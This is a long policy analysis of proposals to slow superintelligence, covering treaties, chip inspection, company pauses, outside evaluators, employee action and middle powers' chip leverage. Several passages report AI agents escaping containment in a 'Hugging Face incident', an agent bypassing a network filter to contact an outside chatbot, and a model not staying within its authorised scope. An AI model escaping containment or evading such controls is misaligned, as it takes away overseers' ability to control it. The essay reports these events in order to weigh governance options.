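Even this slowdown would be extremely fast by ordinary standards. *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, an introduction to an interview with the project's Daniel Kokotajlo, describes an economy that roughly doubles every year, with only 8% of Americans in paid work by the mid-2030s. No economy has ever grown nearly that fast, so these figures are much more speculative than the plan for inspecting chips.

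### How long to wait

MIRI would halt development until alignment is solved, potentially for decades, while Plan A reaches superintelligence after little more than a decade. The two proposals rest on different views of how long an agreement would last and whether AI systems of roughly human ability can safely do the alignment research.

*A short summary of AI 2040 Plan A* argues that a complete and permanent pause, which the scenario calls Plan S, would almost certainly fall apart within a few years or decades. The race would then resume, perhaps when relations between the great powers were worse. The record of arms control partly supports this. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear weapons, broke down over Ukraine in 2023 and expired in 2026, and the 2015 nuclear deal with Iran barely lasted two years.

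According to Friedman's *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Plan A puts the chance that its agreement will collapse or become seriously impaired within ten years at about 48%. If the yearly risk stayed constant, the agreement would have only about a 14% chance of lasting thirty years intact. A strict halt might last a longer or shorter time than Plan A, but anyone who accepts a figure like this should not count on a halt lasting decades.

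Scher and colleagues reply that nobody knows how hard alignment is. A five-year pause might reduce the risk substantially and still be too short, but leaders who have prepared for a long halt can end it early. They call leaving alignment to AI an irresponsible gamble. The first human-level systems might not be able to solve it quickly, and more capable ones would be more dangerous. People would also need good reason to believe that the systems were aligned, or that they could get useful work out of misaligned ones.

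Plan A addresses the last point by treating its AI workers as possible enemies. The Hugging Face incident is a reason to doubt that this would work, because the agents took over the computers meant to contain them, though that test environment was built to a far lower standard than Plan A's. The disagreement is also smaller than it looks, because in the LessWrong discussion of the AI Futures Project's plan, one of the plan's authors called Plan S a serious proposal that "might even be better than Plan A".

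### Hidden chips

If inspectors found 98.5% of the world's advanced AI chips, somebody could still be hiding the other 1.5%. If there were 20 million of these chips, that would be 300,000. Barnett (2026) writes in *The Closing Window* that training a frontier model may take 10,000 to 100,000 chips, so the hidden chips could probably train a model like today's best.

The AI Futures Project calculates that a secret project of this size would need more than a decade to reach an intelligence explosion, which is one reason Plan A aims to finish by 2040. The hidden share of chips would also shrink as factories delivered new ones to inspected sites. If the world's stock doubled every year, the hidden share would fall from 1.5% to about 0.05% in five years.

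Scher and colleagues object to this kind of reassurance because, they argue, the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, not their share of the total. But the share does matter to a government that fears being overtaken, because a rival with 0.05% of the chips will probably not catch up. The absolute number matters more if the government fears losing control of AI, because an uncontrolled system could do enormous harm even if better ones existed elsewhere.

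Plan A adds a risk of theft, because it deliberately creates systems that can do AI research. Running a model takes far fewer chips than training it, so a thief could run a stolen copy on hidden chips. The plan therefore depends on tight security around the data centres.

### Better algorithms

The computation needed to reach a given level of ability has historically fallen about threefold every year. After five years at that rate, a model that now takes 10²⁶ FLOP to train would take about 4 × 10²³, which is below MIRI's upper threshold. Barnett cites estimates as high as 60-fold a year. At that rate, the same model would come close to the lower threshold in two years. Eventually an ordinary computer might be enough to train such a model, and inspecting data centres would then achieve little.

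MIRI proposes banning the research. Plan A would slow it, so that most progress comes from adding chips, which inspectors can count. It would also make research ideas public so that outsiders can judge the risks. In the LessWrong discussion, one reader objected that publishing ideas is how AI has advanced so quickly, and proposed security clearances for researchers and criminal penalties for those who spread ideas. The Plan A team replied that this would make it harder for the public to judge whether AI is safe, but that they were open to it if there were political will and a way to limit the damage.

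Another reader asked what would happen if both governments secretly learned of an extremely efficient algorithm. Either could then run a superintelligence without the other noticing. The first reader agreed that this would be very bad news and saw secrecy mainly as a way to gain time.

One contributor to the scenario prefers to restrict the supply of chips severely and let research on algorithms continue. They expect that this alone could often delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years, because researchers also need chips to test their ideas. This would require less policing of research, but the world would have to give up most of the growth expected under Plan A.

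### Reasons to sign and reasons to stay

Friedman's main objection to Plan A is that the United States and China could fear the same disaster and still disagree about who gets what. Plan A gives Chinese companies access to algorithms and time to catch up. That might persuade Beijing to agree, but it is the concession Washington would be least willing to make. If a deal preserved the American lead, Beijing would see it as containment. Inspections can detect violations, but they don't give either country a reason to stay in the agreement.

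He also thinks the plan moves too fast. It would put about 99% of the world's AI computing under inspection in roughly three years, using equipment that in many cases does not exist yet. An American president would need Congress, the courts and the companies to cooperate. A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubts that the companies would still be private by then, because a government that believed in superintelligence would probably take them over.

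To discourage either side from leaving the agreement, the scenario places Chinese data centres in Canada and American ones in Mongolia, where the other side could easily destroy them. Friedman replies that this could tempt a government to strike first in a crisis, and that Canada and Mongolia might refuse to host them. His first objection is strong. Nuclear deterrence is fairly stable because some weapons would survive an attack, but these data centres would not.

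Friedman reports that members of Plan A's own team individually give it only a 3–15% chance of happening. He would begin with narrower steps, such as advance notifications, shared tests for the most dangerous abilities, limited inspections of civilian data centres and some relief from export controls. MIRI's staged approach begins in a similar way. Such steps are much more likely, but they would not prevent superintelligence unless they led to something stricter in time.

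MIRI's design leaves chips and factories in place, which is a weakness because a country that withdrew from the agreement could resume training quickly. Destroying the chips and factories could give everyone else a decade or more to respond, but people would lose the AI services they already use. Scher and colleagues chose to keep the chips to gain political support, and they admit that this may not be the best balance.

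### Power for the inspectors

Any serious agreement would give governments new power over their own citizens. Governments would know where every large group of chips was, monitor what ran on it and, under MIRI's draft, keep track of thousands of researchers. Scher and colleagues respond that the present course is more likely to lead to dictatorship than an agreement is, because an aligned superintelligence built by a private company could leave between one and ten people in control of the most powerful technology ever made. To prevent abuse, they propose narrow legal powers, multilateral control and transparency. They also note that governments already inspect nuclear sites and restrict what nuclear scientists publish.

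Their comparison is most persuasive to people who think someone could control a superintelligence, which MIRI considers very unlikely. Doomers can more simply answer that surveillance is better than extinction. Someone who thinks both dangers are small has good reason to see the inspectors as the larger threat. The proposed safeguards would work better in a country with independent courts than in China, where the Communist Party already uses AI to strengthen its rule.

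### The cost of delay

Waiting also means losing people whom superintelligence could have saved. About 60 million people die every year. On the very generous assumption that superintelligence would prevent all of these deaths as soon as it arrived, a ten-year delay would lead to 600 million deaths. With 8.2 billion people alive, the delay would have to reduce the chance of extinction by about seven percentage points to save as many lives.

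An estimate of 50% for that chance would easily justify the delay on this count, but an estimate of 5% would not. Counting future generations makes the case for waiting much stronger, since extinction would prevent them from existing. A more realistic view of how quickly cures would reach people also strengthens it.

Under Plan A, the world would use very capable AI during the delay, so it would lose fewer of AI's benefits. Astral Codex Ten describes a scenario in which cancer is cured by 2035. It also argues that over a delay of many decades, the risk of nuclear war or engineered pandemics would add up. MIRI's halt would give up any discoveries that more capable general systems could make.

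### How governments could lose the ability to stop

An agreement that is possible today may be impossible in a few years. *The Closing Window* (Barnett, August 2026) describes 15 ways governments could become unable to restrain AI, and sorts them by how hard they would be to reverse. The table groups them instead by the ability governments would lose.

| Ability | How governments could lose it | Reversible? |
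|---|---|---|
| Keeping AI safe through limits on training compute | Better algorithms, or new kinds of AI that need fewer chips | Almost impossible |
| Keeping dangerous models out of the world | A developer trains one, it leaks, or it spreads by itself | Almost impossible |
| Finding the chips | Smuggling, sales to many small buyers, more chip factories | Difficult |
| Catching large training runs | Methods for training one model across many small sites | Difficult |
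| Restricting research | Researchers move abroad or join secret state programmes | Difficult |
| Winning public support | People and businesses come to depend on AI | Difficult |
| Building a deal around two powers | War between them, or strong AI developers in more countries | Difficult |
| Trusting the monitors on chips | Someone finds a way to fool them | Yes |
| Agreeing on inspections and enforcing them | Company lobbying, distrust, weak threats | Yes |

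Barnett does not predict the order in which governments would lose these abilities. But limits on training compute are already becoming less reliable because algorithms improve every year. Chips are also spreading, partly through legal exports, and frontier developers publish methods for training across separate sites.

The most abrupt loss would come when a developer trained a model that could do AI research by itself. Until then, governments only need to watch the large data centres where training takes place, but afterwards they would also have to control every small cluster that could run the model. Deleting the model would not solve the problem, because nobody has a way to prove to a rival that no copies remain. The best open models are only about a terabyte and fit on a cheap portable drive. METR found it plausible that Anthropic's July models had already crossed the company's early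 warning threshold for automated research, so a model that can do AI research by itself could arrive soon.

There are no clear points of no return, since nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many or what a model will be able to do before it is trained. Barnett therefore advises governments to act early with measures that cost relatively little:

- find existing chips and require new ones to report their location
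- keep chip production in a few countries
- encourage small buyers to rent computing power instead of owning chips
- pay for research on monitoring
- make developers report on their models' abilities
- exchange information with China.

None of these measures stops AI development, so a government could adopt them without deciding whether a halt is justified. They could also help a government race to build advanced AI, since knowing where the chips are makes it easier to keep them from a rival.

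### How far diplomacy has got

American and Chinese officials discussed AI during trade talks in September 2026, and China Daily's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) called the exchanges candid and constructive. Trump and Xi Jinping met in Washington a few days later and agreed to hold a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", which the White House said would meet by November (Berkowitz, 2026, *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*). The two governments also agreed on a channel for warning each other about AI incidents (Stan, 2026, *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*).

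On 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that Trump and Xi would take the dialogue further in Shenzhen, where the Asia-Pacific leaders' summit was due on 18 and 19 November. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) quotes him as expecting the two sides to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping them under human control. He also said that the two countries' interests would not always coincide. Trump and Xi were expected to meet again at the G20 summit in Miami in December.

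None of this limits training, counts chips or admits inspectors. On 26 September, the day after the White House announced the dialogue, Trump said that the United States was "not going to be putting on brakes", according to CBS News. The Straits Times reported that he was reluctant to introduce new guardrails because he wanted to preserve American leadership. In terms of the moratorium model, he behaves like a leader who rates the harm from a catastrophe as low or the value of winning as high.

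The incident channel could still be useful, because if a training run failed or an AI agent attacked foreign computers, a quick explanation might keep the other government from treating the incident as sabotage. IFP (the Institute for Progress, an American think tank) recommends using the dialogue to write joint guidelines for rapid growth in AI capabilities and to prepare verification measures. Verification takes longer to build than any other part of an agreement, and this would start that work without requiring either side to promise a halt.

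Both governments have the means for a joint slowdown, since most leading developers and large data centres are within their reach, and a verified stop would considerably change the odds of a good outcome. Reaching an agreement in time would be harder. The United States and the Soviet Union took nine years to negotiate the first START treaty, signed in 1991. The United States and Russia later needed only about one year for New START, which built on the earlier inspections. If superintelligence is possible by 2028, the United States and China would have to reach an agreement as quickly as that, with no earlier inspections to build on. If it arrives in the 2040s, even a nine-year negotiation would leave years to put the agreement into practice.

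## What can AI companies and their employees do?

Unless governments agree on something stricter, companies will keep making most of the decisions about AI. Barnett and Scher call this path Light-Touch. Governments might demand more information from developers or help them keep foreign spies out, but company leaders would still choose what to build and how fast.

### The case for leaving companies in charge

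MIRI accepts that this path may be slightly less likely than a US national project to lead to war, because the race would be quieter, or to dictatorship, because no single authority would run all development. But MIRI considers it far too dangerous, since nothing in it prevents a loss of control. Companies would also probably release very powerful models openly, and terrorists could use them. Defenders would have AI too, but making a biological weapon is easier than protecting everyone from one.

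Amodei defends a larger role for companies in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026). He argues that the risk depends on how developers train, test and safeguard their models. A careful company can publish safety methods for others to adopt, and its reputation attracts good staff. When people join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says those companies almost always become more interested in the practice, an effect he calls a "race to the top".

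This probably works for practices that require little sacrifice, such as publishing test results. It is less likely to work for slowing down, which could make a company lose its lead. The evidence also comes from Amodei, who runs the company that benefits from the story. He no longer relies on competition alone, and he proposes legislation in the same essay.

### The company's dilemma

A company that stops alone may hand the lead to a less careful rival. In *On The Adolescence of Technology*, Mowshowitz describes Amodei arguing in January 2026 that others would go ahead regardless. Mowshowitz complains that, by making this argument, Amodei committed Anthropic to racing and ruled out most stronger measures.

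Whether the argument justifies staying in the race depends on how much the company speeds up everyone else. Suppose a careful company has a 40% chance of building superintelligence first, and its system would have a 20% chance of escaping control, compared with 30% for a rival's. The overall risk of escape is 26% if the company stays and 30% if it drops out. But if its presence makes everyone hurry and adds five percentage points to both systems' risks, the overall risk if it stays rises to 31%, and the company should drop out.

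For someone who puts the two risks at 94% and 96%, being careful lowers the risk by only 0.8 percentage points, so speeding up the field even slightly cancels that benefit. Nobody can measure these numbers, and company leaders have financial reasons to overestimate how careful they are. Amodei admits that being ahead also speeds up the field, but he thinks Anthropic has reduced the overall risk.

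The calculation leaves out one benefit of stopping. If a leading developer closed its frontier programme because it thought the work too dangerous, governments would find the danger harder to dismiss. The company could do this only once, though, and its researchers might join a rival. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe nobody could build AI safely. He doesn't believe this, and he considers a pause infeasible and undesirable.

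### How much time a company can buy

Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety nonprofit Redwood Research, sorted the options by political will in *Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (2025).

| Plan | Who is willing to act | Time for safety work |
|---|---|---|
| A | Governments reach a strong international agreement that mostly ends the race | Around ten years |
| B | The US government makes protecting the American lead a top security priority | One to three years |
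| C | The leading company will spend much of its lead on safety, without much government help | Part of a lead of two to nine months |
| D | The leading company does not take the danger seriously in practice, but 10 to 30 of its staff do | Almost none beyond what those staff can do with about 3% of its compute |

A company's best course depends on the plan. Under Plan A, it can accept inspections and limits because its rivals face them too. Under Plan B, it should focus on preventing the theft of its models, so that the national lead lasts. Under Plan C, it has to decide when to use up its lead. Under Plan D, the concerned staff have to find safety measures that require few enough resources for their managers to accept.

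The lead in Plan C is the lead over companies that would spend less on safety. If OpenAI and Anthropic both slowed down, their lead would be measured against the next company. But even together they could not gain much time. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Amodei hopes for an extra year or two before models reach critical levels of capability. That is longer than the six months MIRI thinks China would need to catch up, so his proposal needs either a government to lengthen the lead, as in Plan B, or China's cooperation.

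### When to spend the lead

Redwood Research's *Planning for extreme AI risks* advises an imaginary cautious developer, Magma, to scale up aggressively at first. Until AI speeds up AI software research more than about threefold, Magma should use most of its safety resources to warn others of the risks, prepare to use AI for safety research, and make its security extremely strong. After that, it might automate its research safely, join a long coordinated pause, or destroy its position as a developer.

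*Distillation of the AI2040 alignment roadmap* also argues that, under Plan C, a company probably minimises global risk by accepting some danger of losing control early on, so that it has more time later to make the handover of work to AI safe.

Christiano thinks companies should probably slow down now. They need security, governance and risk management in place to be able to slow down later, when it matters most. A company that saves its whole lead for the final stage may be unable to use it, since thieves could copy the model while its developers pause. METR and Redwood measure different things, but METR found even a threefold speedup at Anthropic plausible, so companies may have little time left to prepare.

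Christiano also proposes greater transparency, safety standards shared across companies, and international coordination. He made these proposals in a personal capacity, but he has some power to act on them because he sits on the OpenAI Foundation committee that governs safety and security practices across OpenAI.

Extra months also help only if a company has a sound plan for using them. *We need breadth first AI safety plans* rates Google's April 2025 plan as probably the best of any frontier company's, but lists eight conditions that must all hold for it to work. If each condition independently had a 90% chance of holding, the plan would have a 43% chance of working. The post recommends plans that can succeed in several ways.

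### Pauses and promises in 2026

Anthropic had promised in its Responsible Scaling Policy to pause development if it lacked adequate safeguards, but the version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. In Greenblatt's terms, it would pause only when it has a lead to spend. The new policy is candid about the dilemma, but it removes the promise when the race is closest, which is also when companies are most tempted to cut corners.

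Anthropic had already let an earlier promise lapse. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that the company had released Claude Opus 4 under its third level of safeguards without fully defining the fourth, which it had promised in 2023 to do. Anthropic replied that the 2023 policy was outdated and that the current one did set capability thresholds for the fourth level. Other leading companies had copied the original policy, which supports Amodei's claim about a race to the top. But these policies are voluntary, and any of the companies can revise its own as Anthropic did.

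OpenAI stopped some of its work after the Hugging Face incident. On 18 August it said it had paused training aimed at deployment for two weeks, and it held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. On 20 September an agent in another training run got around a network filter and contacted an outside chatbot, and OpenAI stopped that run. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) reports that by 25 September the company had said it would pause all other training, evaluation and tool use with its most capable models until it was confident in additional safeguards. Days later, Reuters cited a Wall Street Journal report that OpenAI had shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because in tests the model did not reliably stay within its authorised scope.

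Rivals took some similar steps, mostly in response to their own problems. Anthropic halted external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks in August. Meta delayed a model over safety and security concerns, although Mark Zuckerberg implied that the industry didn't need to slow down.

These pauses show that a company can stop dangerous work within days and survive commercially. They probably had little effect on the overall pace. OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra less than a week after restarting its largest run, and Epoch AI was testing GPT-6.2 Astra later in the autumn. A company that shelves a release can also still use the model internally, where the model could speed up research or escape during a test.

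### An appeal to slow down together

Amodei says in his September essay that companies must improve their models more slowly, because AI has sped up its own development since about the summer and because he thinks a more capable version of the Hugging Face swarm could do catastrophic damage. He worries that within 6 to 12 months such a swarm could take over the internet with a botnet, a network of hijacked computers.

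His plan has three steps:

1. Each frontier company gives outside evaluators the kind of access its employees have.
2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress.
3. Democratic governments try to coordinate with authoritarian ones.

Companies would keep training models throughout the slowdown. According to Mint's *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei explains why we must slow the pace*, Amodei wants them to use the time gained to run their operations better, improve alignment, study how models work inside, and test them more thoroughly.

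Anthropic committed only to the evaluators. Altman agreed that the industry should "pace the frontier" and promised evaluators too. According to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*, Musk endorsed the appeal but said that research was unlikely to slow, though companies could keep new capabilities from the public. In that case, an intelligence explosion could continue inside the companies, out of public view.

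In November Meta's Alexandr Wang also urged the industry to leave its "default path". Common Dreams reported that Will Fithian, a statistician at Berkeley, pointed out that Wang did not say Meta would slow down or that the government should make it. Chinese companies have even less reason to follow an American appeal. Alberto writes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that the state newspaper Global Times described Amodei's plan as an attempt to hold back China's AI development.

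Competition law may be an obstacle even for American companies that want to slow down together, because an agreement to improve models more slowly could look like rivals colluding to hold back their products. Amodei says some useful forms of coordination will need government support for reasons like this. In the meantime, companies can share safety research and pause individually, but each has to worry that the others will carry on.

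### Letting outsiders inspect

Outside evaluators can make a company's promise to slow down believable, because rivals would no longer have to take the company's word for what it was training. The evaluators cannot slow a company down by themselves. Amodei compares them to the supervisors that regulators sometimes place inside banks.

On 18 September more than 100 people signed the AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026). The letter says that evaluators should control what they publish, have no other significant business with the company, and receive no payment that depends on their findings. It also says that companies should admit several organisations with different expertise and let them disclose the terms of their access.

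Anthropic began giving METR employee-like access in October, as *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* describes the terms. Six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They can't access customer data, legally privileged information or the models' architecture. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can demand narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public without revealing the redacted material.

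METR has the highest of three levels of access. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, has the lowest, at which evaluators do narrow investigations and need Anthropic's approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, an AI business owned by Accenture, a consulting firm that has a large commercial partnership with Anthropic. That partnership is hard to reconcile with the letter's rule on other business. METR's arrangement comes much closer to what Amodei promised.

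OpenAI followed on 16 November with agreements that give four assessors (METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire) access to some unreleased models, source code and training data. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of partners but concludes that the terms fall short of the employee-like access Altman had promised. METR can set its own priorities, but only within OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run (training in which a model learns from rewards). Goodfire will mainly help OpenAI's researchers, which Mowshowitz thinks looks much like contract work.

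Apollo will have six people inside OpenAI for four months. According to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026), OpenAI may withhold information for reasons of security, intellectual property or technical difficulty, and it chooses which staff the six can talk to. But OpenAI may not demand a redaction just because a finding is unfavourable, and Apollo can explain how redactions weaken its conclusions.

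A rival followed Anthropic within about a month, though with weaker terms. The inspections could improve the odds if evaluators find a danger that the company missed or kept quiet about. Neither company has given the evaluators the power to stop a training run, so someone else would have to act on their findings.

### The White House accord

On 29 September Trump and the leaders of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* names the companies as Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and Nvidia. They agreed to four layers of control:

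- technical and operational controls that monitor what models can do and whether they are aligned, and keep them from hacking other systems
- an internal team that checks whether those controls work
- an independent outside auditor or evaluator
- an independent committee of the board that receives everyone's reports and makes sure that problems are fixed.

The accord brought in companies that had not made Anthropic's September pledge, and OpenAI cited it when it announced its assessors. But the accord creates no legal duty. Trump called it morally binding and said AI companies should police themselves. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that it names no common auditor and no testing method, so each company can choose an evaluator and a test that suit it. The four layers also don't limit how fast anyone improves a model.

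### Asking for regulation

A law would solve the dilemma better than a promise because it would bind rivals too. It could also permit coordination that competition law might otherwise forbid. OpenAI called for mandatory national rules on 9 September. In November Amodei proposed legislation with five elements: risk assessments, testing and audits, embedded evaluators, speed limits that prevent full recursive self-improvement, and a slower frontier overall. He said Anthropic had taken first steps towards following these principles voluntarily and hoped to make them more formal over time.

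Companies can ask for a law, but only Congress and the president can pass one. Amodei worries about how long this takes, and in *Policy on the AI Exponential* he compares political institutions to Treebeard, the walking tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a whole day to say hello. Trump's opposition is another obstacle, since Congress would need a two-thirds vote in both chambers to override his veto.

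People have accused Amodei of seeking rules that would protect his company from competitors. The accusation is a good reason to check any company's proposal closely, especially for costs that only large developers could afford. It is a weaker objection to speed limits, which would restrict the leading developers most.

California sued OpenAI in November, and the state's attorney general claimed that the Hugging Face breach was one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control", according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. If such suits succeed, carelessness will cost companies more even without a new federal law.

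### Letters and resignations

Employees can act before their company or Congress does, and few people have their skills. A good researcher who leaves is hard to replace and may take years of unpublished knowledge to a competitor.

*Pacing the Frontier*, a collective letter by AI company staff, had more than 1,100 signatories at its launch. That would be about 11% of qualified researchers if there are 10,000 of them and every signatory is one, but many signatories may do other work. Signing a letter requires little of employees, and managers can ignore it. But it can show employees how many colleagues agree with them, which they would need to know before attempting anything riskier together.

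Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September and warned that AI could kill all humans. He left before his equity vested, according to NDTV, so he gave up money by resigning. Alberto credits his resignation with making concern about safety mainstream. Amodei published his appeal days later, and its title shares a phrase with the staff letter. Staff pressure may have influenced Amodei, but his essay gives other reasons, and Altman said that OpenAI had been discussing the subject for weeks.

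Resigning can also reduce safety. Under Greenblatt's Plan D, a few dozen concerned people inside the leading company do most of the useful work, and if one of them resigned, a manager could fill the position with someone less careful. An employee who can still get a dangerous experiment cancelled has more reason to stay, while resigning makes most sense for someone who has little influence inside the company or knows something that the public should hear.

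### Reporting wrongdoing

Only insiders can check some of AI companies' promises. In 2024 Jan Leike, who had left OpenAI's safety team, said the company had not kept its pledge to devote 20% of its compute to safety. Altman reaffirmed the pledge. The Decoder's *OpenAI gives US government early access to new frontier AI models* reported that he also said OpenAI had removed contract clauses that let it revoke employees' stock options and required them to keep silent.

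California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, protects employees who report catastrophic risks from frontier models, but only if their job is to assess or manage serious safety incidents. An engineer who comes across a problem by chance may have to rely on other laws. Employees could also report problems to embedded evaluators. METR has asked developers to allow private interviews with staff. Apollo can publish what OpenAI employees tell it only if the company formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently, but it can say when OpenAI refuses to confirm something.

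### Refusing to work

In 2018 thousands of Google employees signed a letter against Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used AI to analyse drone footage, and about a dozen resigned. Google decided not to renew its contract. Other companies took over the work, and in 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons. Employees can change what their own company does, but to slow the whole industry they would need employees at competing companies to refuse such work as well.

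Nearly all of OpenAI's staff threatened to quit in 2023, which brought Altman back and showed how much power employees have when they act together. But many of them held equity in the company they were defending. A strike to slow AI development could reduce the value of employees' shares, so far fewer people would probably join.

Automated research would eventually remove this power, though the power may grow at first. If AI doubles what each researcher can achieve, a company loses twice as much research when one leaves. Once AI can also choose the research questions and judge the results, the company loses almost nothing when a researcher leaves. AI does not seem to have reached that point yet, since people still supplied most of the key ideas behind OpenAI's latest models.

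Employees who want to use their leverage therefore have more reason to act now than to wait for a system that alarms them. They could ask for measures that would still be useful once they became replaceable, such as a right to speak privately to evaluators, a published rule for when training must stop, and an outside body with authority to enforce that rule.

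## What can states without leading AI companies do?

Nearly all the companies and employees who could slow AI development from inside the industry are in the United States or China. The governments of Germany, Brazil and Australia can't order any of them to stop, but their citizens face the same dangers from an AI system that nobody controls or a foreign government in command of one.

People often call countries with capable governments and industries but no frontier AI developer *middle powers*. As the Foundation for American Innovation's *The race worth winning* notes, they do not control whether or how AI gets built. The United States and China host about 90% of the world's supercomputing capacity, according to the European Council on Foreign Relations paper *Capability club*. In 2024 the two countries released 73 leading models, and the rest of the world released 13. Anton Leicht of the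 Carnegie Endowment wants allied democracies to build frontier models together. He estimates that this would cost about $500 billion over four years, according to an interview published by Tom Reed. A large group of countries could afford that, but it would start well behind and add another competitor to the race.

The traditional alternative is to side with a great power and hope that it wins. *Modeling the geopolitics of AI development* calls this the "Vassal's Wager". The patron has to build superintelligence first, keep control of it and avoid a major war. Even then, the ally could do nothing if the patron chose to ignore the ally's sovereignty. Suppose the patron has a 60% chance of winning the race and, if it wins, an 80% chance of keeping control, a 90% chance of avoiding war and a 70% chance of treating its ally well. The wager then has about a 30% chance of succeeding.

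The order that took Mythos and Fable offline in June 2026 showed how little allies can rely on access to American AI models. Less than two weeks earlier, Anthropic had extended access to Mythos to governments and institutions in fifteen partner countries (Winter-Levy 2026, *How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race*), and the US government did not need consent from any of them to cut it off.

### Refusing to supply chips

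An advanced AI chip depends on machines, materials and factories in several countries, and some production steps have only one or two good suppliers.

| Country | What it controls | What limits its freedom to use it |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | ASML is the only maker of extreme ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which print the most advanced chips | The machines contain American technology, and ASML earns around 30% of its revenue in China |
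| Taiwan | TSMC makes most of the world's most advanced chips | Taiwan relies on American support against China, and TSMC is building factories in Arizona |
| South Korea | SK Hynix and Samsung make most of the fast memory that AI chips need | The country relies on American troops, and the American company Micron makes similar memory |
| Japan | Its companies make most of the light-sensitive chemicals used to print advanced chips | The country relies on American troops, and customers can develop other suppliers |

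So far the Netherlands has used its position mostly at the US government's request. In 2019, under heavy US pressure, it blocked ASML's first sale of an EUV machine to China (IO+, *ASML caught between US and China over MATCH Act*, 2026). Chinese companies then bought older deep ultraviolet (DUV) machines, and factories now use them to make Huawei's AI chips.

A bill before the US Congress, the MATCH Act, would give the Netherlands and Japan 150 days to adopt American restrictions on DUV machines. If they refused, the United States could enforce the restrictions itself. IO+'s *Dutch reject US MATCH act over ASML export controls* (2026) reports that the Dutch government considers this a violation of its sovereignty. Prime Minister Rob Jetten called the bill "extremely unwise" in early December, and the EU's trade commissioner said allies must agree on controls, not have them imposed. Both statements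 appear in *US bid to extend China tech curbs comes at allies’ expense* in Global Times, a Chinese state newspaper with an interest in the dispute. China can punish the Dutch too, for example by restricting exports of raw materials. It has also adopted decrees against foreign companies that break contracts to comply with another country's sanctions.

This dispute is about who decides on sales to China. Nobody in The Hague is proposing to withhold machines to slow AI. Withholding them from the United States would be far harder than defying it over a bill, because ASML builds the light sources for its EUV machines in San Diego and Washington could stop production in return.

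Together, the four countries could slow both great powers, and they could do it faster by refusing to service chipmaking machines than by refusing to sell them. Two Chinese memory makers have stockpiled enough DUV machines for three years of expansion, but IO+ reports that without ASML's servicing, the output of Chinese factories would deteriorate within 12 to 18 months. A halt to exports from Taiwan would affect American companies even sooner.

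But developers would keep the chips they already had. If the world's stock of chips normally doubles every year, stopping all growth for two years would leave them with a quarter of what they would otherwise have had, and they could still improve their algorithms. The great powers would also start building their own supply chains, which might take a few years. When Japan restricted exports of three chipmaking chemicals to South Korea in 2019, Korean companies found other suppliers and began making more at home.

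A joint refusal could therefore delay superintelligence by a few years, which would noticeably improve humanity's odds if governments used the time to agree on a halt. The refusal would have to begin before anyone trained a model able to do AI research by itself, because after that the existing chips might be enough to build superintelligence.

### Trading chips for access

Winter-Levy argues that controlling a supply chokepoint is valuable in almost every future. It is most valuable if AI advances quickly and the best models stay far ahead of cheap alternatives, because the United States would then have the motive and the ability to keep those models for itself. In that case, a supplier may prefer to bargain with its chips rather than withhold them.

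Forethought has published a plan mainly for democracies with some influence over AI, such as Britain, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. Under the plan, these states would help the United States stay ahead of China and insist on the same access to frontier AI as American companies, and comparable access for their armed forces. They could strengthen their position by hosting data centres in return for guaranteed access, and by using so much AI that developers would lose a great deal of money by cutting them off.

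The bargain depends on a threat. If Washington refused, a middle power would have to be willing to send its chips and chipmaking machines to China, the only other source of frontier AI. Even according to the plan, this is far outside what politicians will currently consider. Japan would be helping a military rival, and Taiwan would be arming the country that claims its territory. American officials know this, so they may not believe the threat.

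Even a good bargain might not last, because a country with superintelligence may no longer need anyone else's chips. Forethought suggests that allies demand a way to destroy American data centres if the United States breaks the agreement. They could also ask for a superintelligence that refuses to attack other countries. This would bind the United States only if it could not retrain the system, replace it or switch it off, which would mean permanently handing over military power to an AI. Inspectors would have to judge whether that AI or the American government would win a fight between them, which is much harder than checking how the AI was trained.

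Several governments could carry out the more modest parts of the plan now. Access would protect them against falling behind economically but not against a loss of control, and their help might bring superintelligence sooner.

### Rules for a large market

The European Union has about 450 million consumers and a law that covers AI models themselves. Under its AI Act, providers of the most capable general-purpose models must assess and reduce "systemic" risks, protect their models from theft and report serious incidents. The law presumes that a model is in this group if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Companies can show compliance by following a code of practice published in 2025, which lists loss of control among the risks they must assess. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code, but Meta refused.

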